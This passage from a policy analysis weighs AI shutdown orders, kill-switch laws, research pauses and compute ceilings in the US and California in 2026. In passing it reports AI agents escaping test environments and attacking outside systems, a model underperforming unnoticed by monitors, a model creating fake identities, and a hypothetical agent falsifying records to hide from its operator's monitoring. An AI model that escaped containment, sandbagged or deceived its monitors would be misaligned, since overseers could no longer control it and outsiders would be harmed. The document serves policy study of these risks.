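Excluding tests makes sense because developers who risked an order over their results would have a reason to test less, or to avoid the tests most likely to find a problem. Researchers set up situations in which a model may lie or resist being switched off, because they need to know whether it will. OpenAI found, for example, that Astra could underperform on request without its monitors noticing. Without the exclusion, this finding might have counted as concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and OpenAI would have had to report it and risk an order.

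But the tests that most need protection are also the ones in which developers remove a model's safeguards. If the exclusion applies even when an agent escapes the test environment, it protects the developer but not the strangers who never agreed to take part. A better exclusion would cover a test only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment. It would still cover a model that deceived its testers, but not one that broke into someone else's computer. Congress would have to make this change. The secretary could not make it by rule, because the duty to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents.

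California's lawsuit against OpenAI treats the company's careless testing as the offence itself, although the same testing could be a defence under the federal bill. According to the California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026), the state claims that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

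### Orders, appeals and penalties

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could require the company to stop running a model, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The list is not exhaustive, so an order might also stop training, but a company could argue that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to include it.

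Under the bill, the secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model down, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company may rely on the model. Companies would have to be ready to take these steps when there was "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary could give orders only after an incident had occurred.

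A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check its compliance by audit or inspection. Preserving the weights makes a mistaken halt easier to reverse and lets investigators study the model, but someone could steal the saved weights.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not specify how strong the evidence of an incident must be, so the court would probably apply the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions, which require officials to give reasons and have some evidence.

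The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, and it does not require officials to list what the company must fix or to lift the order once the company has fixed it. A developer that needed three months to repair a model would by then have passed both the 48-hour and the 60-day limits, and could only hope that the secretary decided to withdraw the order. The American drug regulator, by contrast, must tell a sponsor what would end a clinical hold and must respond within 30 days of a complete answer. Congress could add a similar duty, or make each order lapse after a few weeks unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

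Disobeying an order would bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the maximum fine from revenue, at least for a while. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

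Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so under this rule it could have waited until 4 August to tell the government. Non-public information that a company submits would be exempt from freedom of information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws, but it would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. Officials would have to explain each order in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

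### California's vetoed bill and the 2026 proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed a kill-switch requirement in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The requirement concerned developers' ability to carry out a shutdown, which is separate from whether officials may order one.

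Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that his main objection was that it covered all large models regardless of their risks, instead of high-risk models of any size. The law he signed the following year required less. A California State Assembly analysis of a draft of that law describes its shutdown provision as a disclosure requirement only, which would not have obliged developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down.

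Newsom returned to the idea after the July attack and other escapes. In September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents defeating companies' security protocols, "at times independently and at times collectively". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures under consideration, including a kill switch, had been in the bill Newsom vetoed. The order did not impose a kill switch but, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, asked experts whether a mandatory one was technically feasible and would work.

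The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models during training and development as well as after release. Developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also proposes a power to limit the use of AI to build more capable AI.

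These proposals partly address Newsom's objection to the 2024 bill, because a shutdown order would depend on evidence about a particular model, not on its size. But the baseline standards would still apply to developers whose models had shown no sign of danger.

### How much evidence California would require

Press accounts differ on what would trigger a shutdown order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, states that officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* refers to systems that officials "deem dangerous", and the governor's summary refers only to an emergency.

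These descriptions would lead to very different laws. If officials only had to deem a model dangerous, a court could do little more than check that they were sincere. "Compelling evidence" is much more demanding, but it has no settled place among the usual legal standards. Legislators could replace it with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard that American judges already know how to apply and that requires considerably more than a 50 per cent probability.

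A standard that high suits a complete shutdown but is too strict for milder measures. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that an agent will disable a hospital network tomorrow and cause $1 billion in damage. Disconnecting the agent for two days would cost its developer $5 million and prevent an expected loss of $100 million. This is clearly worthwhile, but the standard would rule it out, because a 10 per cent chance is not compelling evidence that an attack is imminent. The federal bill has the opposite problem, since the same minor incident could allow any order, limited only by the word "proportionate". Either law would work better if stronger measures required stronger evidence.

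According to UA.News, California officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. An emergency order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
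| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A catastrophe is imminent, or there is a serious risk of losing control |
| Evidence | The secretary "determines" that it occurred | "Compelling evidence", according to UA.News |
| Developer's chance to act first | Not required | Officials step in if the developer does not act |
| Severity | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
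| Court review | Within 60 days of the order | Available, with a possible temporary injunction |
| End | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |

The federal trigger is easier to prove because investigators can examine an event that has already happened, but it comes too late to prevent the first disaster, although it may prevent a second. California's trigger could prevent the first, but officials would have to predict it, and tests of frontier models are a poor guide to when a model will do harm. Adam Thierer generally opposes advance controls but would accept them for a class of dangers close to the imminent catastrophe that California's trigger requires.

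### Developers act first

The developer would have the first chance to contain a problem. CalMatters reports that the state could use its power when companies refuse to act. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the state would intervene when a company is unable or unwilling to act. The broader condition is better because a company that has lost control of its model may be willing to stop it but unable to.

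Letting the developer act first is usually quicker and less intrusive, but a company could spend days claiming to work on the problem, so the law would need a short deadline. A few hours seems reasonable, given that OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to check a serious alert before pausing.

This condition would probably have prevented California from stopping the test before the July attack. OpenAI had already acted by shutting down its package service, and it restarted the tests because it thought it had repaired the fault. Officials would have needed compelling evidence that the repair was inadequate and that something catastrophic or uncontrollable would follow. If an independent team had already tried to break out, officials might have had evidence that the repair was inadequate, but they could hardly have had evidence that something catastrophic or uncontrollable would follow.

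California's proposals on testing and reporting might have helped more than the shutdown power. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and, according to Al Bayan, set a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. They would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Independent testers with continuing access to OpenAI's systems might have noticed the agents' message board, whose importance the company's leaders had missed.

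Those testers would have to be willing to report bad news about a client. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated the July attack, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The report suggests that the state consider choosing which auditor evaluates which company, and that it license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or lack expertise. These measures would make auditors' findings a more reliable basis for a shutdown order.

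### Whether a shutdown would work

A legal power to stop a model is useless if nobody can carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could stop a model both quickly and lawfully by cutting off its electricity.

Cutting the power is the last of six steps in their analysis. Before that, the developer or the company running the model can detect the problem, disconnect the model from the network and cancel its passwords, then shut it down. If that fails, the data centre's operator can switch off the machines, or officials can try to make network companies disconnect the site. Each step can fail for its own reason. An agent may have passwords nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers the developer does not control. Disconnecting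 a site requires reaching every company that connects it, and one missed connection may let the agent continue.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity may not shut it down, because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. Officials also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train one. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power will not stop it.

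Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous agent running on computers that officials can identify. In their example, a medium-sized company turns a licensed frontier model into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The frontier model's developer cannot switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines running it.

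The federal bill would be of little use in this case. The company running the agent might earn far less than $500 million a year from it, in which case the secretary could not give it orders. The original developer might well be covered, but it could not carry out the order. A power to give orders to data centres would fill part of this gap, because their operators can physically switch off the machines. That power would have to take account of the data centres' other customers, whose computers may be in the same building and may hold a hospital's records.

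California's report addresses some of these problems. According to Al Bayan, developers would have to prepare plans with cloud companies to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test the plans to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

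Without regular drills, officials may rely on a kill switch that does not work. A drill might have shown OpenAI sooner that a version of its research model was still running after the July shutdown. The federal bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, and officials to check that companies have obeyed an order, but it does not explicitly require drills.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. They expect that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option will be to go to court, which takes time. These concerns strongly support making arrangements with data centres and network companies in advance, but they are a weaker argument against emergency powers. Most models run on computers that their developers control, so a clear order may be enough to make a reluctant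 developer act.

### Prospects for the two proposals

H.R. 9917 does not appear to have advanced since Lieu introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so Lieu will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where he may find more support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, could still veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

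Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could affect California's plans by overriding some state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it, and according to Lau and colleagues, her new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a Californian shutdown power would probably survive. They also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the *deployment* of catastrophically risky models. Like much of the federal bill, that authority would do little about a dangerous test inside a company.

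California may act before Congress does. The report's recommendations have no legal force until the legislature adopts them, and members can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The drafters of any bill will have to define "compelling evidence" and decide how long a developer has to act before the state steps in.

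## Stopping research before any incident: moratoria and caps on self-improvement

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident, and California's shutdown power would require strong evidence that a catastrophe was close. Other proposals would stop research earlier, before any model has harmed anyone. Their triggers are a forecast of danger, a level of ability, or an amount of computing power.

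Several proposals to stop research before any incident target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and these then do the same. The fear is that each model will shorten the time needed to build the next, until people can no longer study one model before it has built another.

### California's proposed cap

California's November report recommends giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input, which no company claims to have achieved. CalMatters describes the proposed limits more broadly, as covering the use of AI to design AI. Under the Governor's definition, a cap would take effect only once people had no input, which is probably too late, while the broader definition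 could cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to correct some training code.

According to Al Bayan, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research, and the state could restrict that research if it carried catastrophic risks. State law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Officials would therefore have to forecast whether research that has hurt nobody could lead to such an event. The governor's summary does not specify how strong the evidence must be, what would end the cap, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

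The effect of a cap would depend heavily on whether it was set as a share of a company's computing power or as a fixed amount. If a company could spend 20 per cent of its computing power on automated research, it could double that research by doubling its data centres. A fixed amount would prevent this, but better methods would let the company do more research within the same limit each year. The disclosure rule is easier to defend than the cap because it costs little and officials could use it to see how fast automated research was growing before they had to decide anything.

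### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a mandatory delay before new frontier models can work on future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical account of his essay, reports that Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from doing so for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

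Suppose the first model in a series takes six months to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The second takes three months, the third six weeks, and so on.

| Waiting period | Time to build five models | Most models a year once building takes almost no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.6 months | No limit |
| 14 days | 13.5 months | 26 |
| 60 days | 19.5 months | 6 |
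| 90 days | 23.5 months | 4 |

The table exaggerates the delay, because people and older models could continue the research while the new model waited. A company could also build fewer models and make each a bigger advance, since the rule counts models, not how much each one improves.

Even so, this is the easiest of the self-improvement proposals to justify as proportionate. It stops one use of one model and allows testing to continue. It also ends on a set date unless the agency extends it, which would prevent the kind of official delay that prolonged the pauses on gain-of-function research.

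### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and that Logan Kilpatrick of Google spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" there.

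On the other hand, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, research goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

With *a* at 26 per cent, research is only 1.35 times as fast. It is twice as fast at 50 per cent and ten times as fast at 90 per cent. Real gains would be smaller wherever AI's work takes time, needs checking, or has to wait for chips to run experiments.

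In 2026, officials could not have used these figures to argue that a runaway loop had begun. But if they waited for progress to double, the warning might come late, because the formula gives small gains for a long time and then very large ones. The share of research that AI leads would give an earlier warning, provided someone other than the developer measured it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' announcement, states that the pause would last until the department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.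 After that, companies would submit plans before developing a model and need approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause would therefore start without any finding about a particular model, and officials would control when it ended. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research also could not end until a new policy was in place, and setting up a cabinet department is a bigger task. Congress could limit the delay by making the pause expire on a fixed date unless it voted to continue.

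The permanent ban depends on a system's capability, which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their announcement of 23 September covers a system that exceeds humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the early definition, while the later one would let a developer dispute for years what counts as most domains.

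The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. A ban on the capacity to deceive would already cover a commercial model, Astra, which created fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. It could also cover models that researchers train to lie in order to study lying. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

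MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that under the bill, a company could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Such penalties might suit someone who secretly built a forbidden system, but they fit badly with a definition so unclear that experts could disagree about whether a model meets it.

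Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, after several escapes over the summer. It argued that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. This is overstated, since OpenAI had paused some of its work in August. The bill has some support inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

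Sanders had tried to limit the supply of computing power earlier in the year. His March bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Existing data centres would keep running, so the bill would slow the growth of frontier AI without stopping any current experiment.

A proposed California ballot initiative would instead apply to particular advances. According to a fiscal estimate published by the California Attorney General, a commission would review companies' notices of planned "capability expansions" and could delay some of these expansions, subject to deadlines. Officials would at least have a specific plan to assess, which the Sanders–Casar pause does not require.

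### An international pause based on computing power

Researchers have also designed pauses that many countries would enforce together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling. The EU presumes that models trained with more than this pose systemic risk and supervises them more closely, whereas the pause button would stop the training run.

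Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, the institute that published the study of Asilomar, describes a similar plan in *The Closing Window*. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let foreign inspectors check the results. They would also restrict research that made the ceiling easier to evade. Companies could keep running existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

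Al Ramiah and colleagues add controls on the chips themselves. A chip might be designed not to exceed a set number of operations, or to work only with a licence its owner must renew. Sellers would check their customers' identities, and regulators could seize chips or fine data centres. Some of the hardware controls are not ready to use.

| | California's cap | Sanders–Casar bill | Compute-based pause |
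| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | AI used to build more capable AI | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | Training above a ceiling, and research that undermines the ceiling |
| Trigger | A forecast of catastrophic risk | Enactment for the pause, capability for the ban | The size of the training run |
| Enforcement | Disclosure of computing power, with no penalty in the governor's summary | Monitoring, dissolution and prison | Chip tracking, monitored data centres and foreign inspectors |
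| Exit condition | None in the governor's summary | New rules and a review process for the pause, none for the ban | Temporary in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, but the ceiling only determines when it starts |

### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

Computing power has advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate how much a run will use before it starts, and inspectors can count the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer computing power to tests of dangerous abilities, because a test can only find dangers that somebody has thought of.

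But a training run's size does not show that it is dangerous. In the invented example used earlier, one run in a thousand would cause a serious accident, and a pause triggered by size alone would stop all thousand. If each pause cost $200 million, an accident would have to cost more than $200 billion to justify this, even if pausing always prevented it. People who favour a compute-based pause generally expect far greater losses than that, so their case depends on the forecast of catastrophe and not on the measurement of compute.

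The link between size and ability also weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and someone has 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Years from now | Training time if the need falls threefold a year | Training time if it falls sixtyfold a year |
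| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 48 days |
| 2 | 322 days | 19 hours |
| 3 | 107 days | 19 minutes |

The model falls below a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations after about two years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster rate. The faster rate is unlikely to last for three years, but even the slower one would quickly make a fixed ceiling obsolete.

A developer could also split one training run among many small groups of chips, each below the size that governments monitor. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups, limiting their memory, or asking internet companies to look for suspicious transfers of data. These measures would be more intrusive, and a competent developer might still evade some of them. A limit on training also doesn't prevent a developer from making an existing model more capable by letting it work for longer on each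 problem.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the ceiling, lowering it if a new model matches an older one's results on a broad set of tests with less computation. This means relying partly on the kind of tests they distrust, although measuring general ability is easier than finding every danger.

California's 2025 expert report gives computing power a smaller role. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* quotes the report's description of computing power as an "initial filter" for finding companies that may need closer scrutiny. This role suits it better because a threshold that only starts an inspection can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. Jackson reports that the experts also wanted regulators to consider risk evaluations and how widely people use a model.

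### The closing-window argument

Barnett argues that governments should prepare now, mainly because they could lose the ability to stop AI development before they decide to use it. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Smuggling, distributed training and more efficient methods could weaken the control this gives governments. He lists 15 such changes and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including efficiency gains and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Because nobody can tell when a halt will become impossible, he recommends acting early.

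His claim about trained models is well supported. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. OpenAI struggled even to find every running copy of its own research model in July. The Sanders–Casar bill's plan to supervise the destruction of superintelligence would face the same problem.

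The claim about efficiency is partly right, because researchers can't be made to forget a better training method. But by the time a small group can train a model as capable as today's best, defenders may have had similar models for years and used them to fix flaws in software. That would reduce the danger from hacking much more than the danger from biological weapons.

The case for urgency is weaker for chip production. Barnett himself expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make them without enormous factories. Still, officials may later have to look for any untracked chips sold now, which is a good reason to start a register soon.

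Barnett writes that his recommendations would cost relatively little today, which is plausible for a chip register. However, he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and warns that by allowing such a model we may lose the option of restraint. A model that leads a quarter of its developer's research may be close to that description. If it is, preserving the option would require stopping frontier training now, at an enormous cost. The argument therefore supports tracking chips much more strongly than a halt. Justifying a halt would take evidence that the next models could start a runaway loop. Supporters of radical optionality could accept the register and reject the halt.

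### Whether to wait for evidence

When Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill, he wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew its evidence from historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research, not only from records of past harm. According to Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the report described AI's ability to lie strategically as "currently benign" but said it could be a sign of future harm. It also warned that the opportunity to set effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely".

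In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues similarly argued that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to such calls for evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is valuable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, and familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that bring evidence to light.

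Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, apply the same criticism to Newsom, comparing his working group to those industries' "deny and delay playbook". They also complain that the group's report hardly considered making AI companies liable for harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Newsom signed a law on frontier AI about three months after the report. But he did not reconsider a kill switch until after the July 2026 attack.

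The harm from waiting was tolerable in that case, but waiting would be a terrible policy for a danger whose first example might kill millions of people. Against such a danger, officials have to rely on evidence that falls short of harm, such as escapes from tests. Casper and colleagues' argument supports making companies disclose this evidence more strongly than it supports a general halt, because if the evidence is missing only because a company has kept it secret, making the company release it is less intrusive. If the company refuses, officials have better grounds to stop the experiment, just as the American drug regulator can stop a trial when it has too little information.

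### The costs of a pause

A long pause would delay any benefits of the next models. Casar expects AI to contribute to medical breakthroughs, and says his bill would not pause all AI systems. The harm to patients would therefore depend on whether medical research needs the most advanced general models or can use existing and specialised ones.

Safety research would suffer too. The UK AI Security Institute learned how Astra behaves around forbidden targets by testing it, and could not have learned this from an older model that behaved differently. Researchers could study existing models during a pause in training, but a pause in testing would prevent even that. Amodei would exempt safety work from his waiting period. This exemption is sensible but open to abuse, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

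Rivalry with China is the objection President Trump stresses most. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Four 90-day waits, almost a year in total, could use up that lead if they delayed progress by their full length and Chinese developers did not slow down, but a single six-week delay would not. Some of the lead might also survive a pause because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to query and learn from.

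This is a good argument for seeking an agreement with China but a weaker argument against any domestic limit. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to pursue such agreements, but its pause would not depend on reaching one. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be easier to negotiate than a shared ban.

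Critics also suspect established companies of using safety rules to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams let those developers write the rules. He adds that Amodei explains at length how to make AI safe but not how to restrain the officials who would hold power over it. Personal ties give critics some reason for concern, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's 2025 report, responded to the 2026 recommendations as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

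Whether a pause helps incumbents depends on its design. Approval procedures favour companies that can afford lawyers and tests, while a ceiling on training lets smaller developers catch up with leaders that have already reached it. Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. It has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it paused general releases of new frontier models. This is costly if its rivals continue, and Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic would also benefit from a law that made Google wait.

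The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to help the government respond better to automated AI research by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The institute also recommends that the centre write guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability, and that work on technology for verifying what others do with AI be sped up. These measures would cost far less than a pause and would make a later halt better informed, but they would not stop a dangerous experiment in the meantime.

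### The politics of slowing down in 2026

Amodei first called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CalMatters reports that several industry leaders endorsed him, while Trump called such appeals a "conspiracy". On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and not rein it in.

A week later Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it neither triggers a halt nor provides a way to impose one. It may still produce useful evidence if the auditors are independent and publish their findings.

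In his November essay, Amodei went further and asked Congress for a binding limit. Sanders and Casar had wanted their own bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. Democrats have since won, but Trump could veto the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

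Newsom presented California's plan in Washington on 18 November as a template for federal law. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan" (2026) reports that a series of outages had disrupted flights, email and banking, and that the public feared AI was involved. Federal officials attributed the outages to separate technical failures, but lawmakers doubted this explanation. If those officials had already had the power to halt research because danger was forecast, they would have faced strong pressure to use it that week, before anyone had established that AI was to blame.
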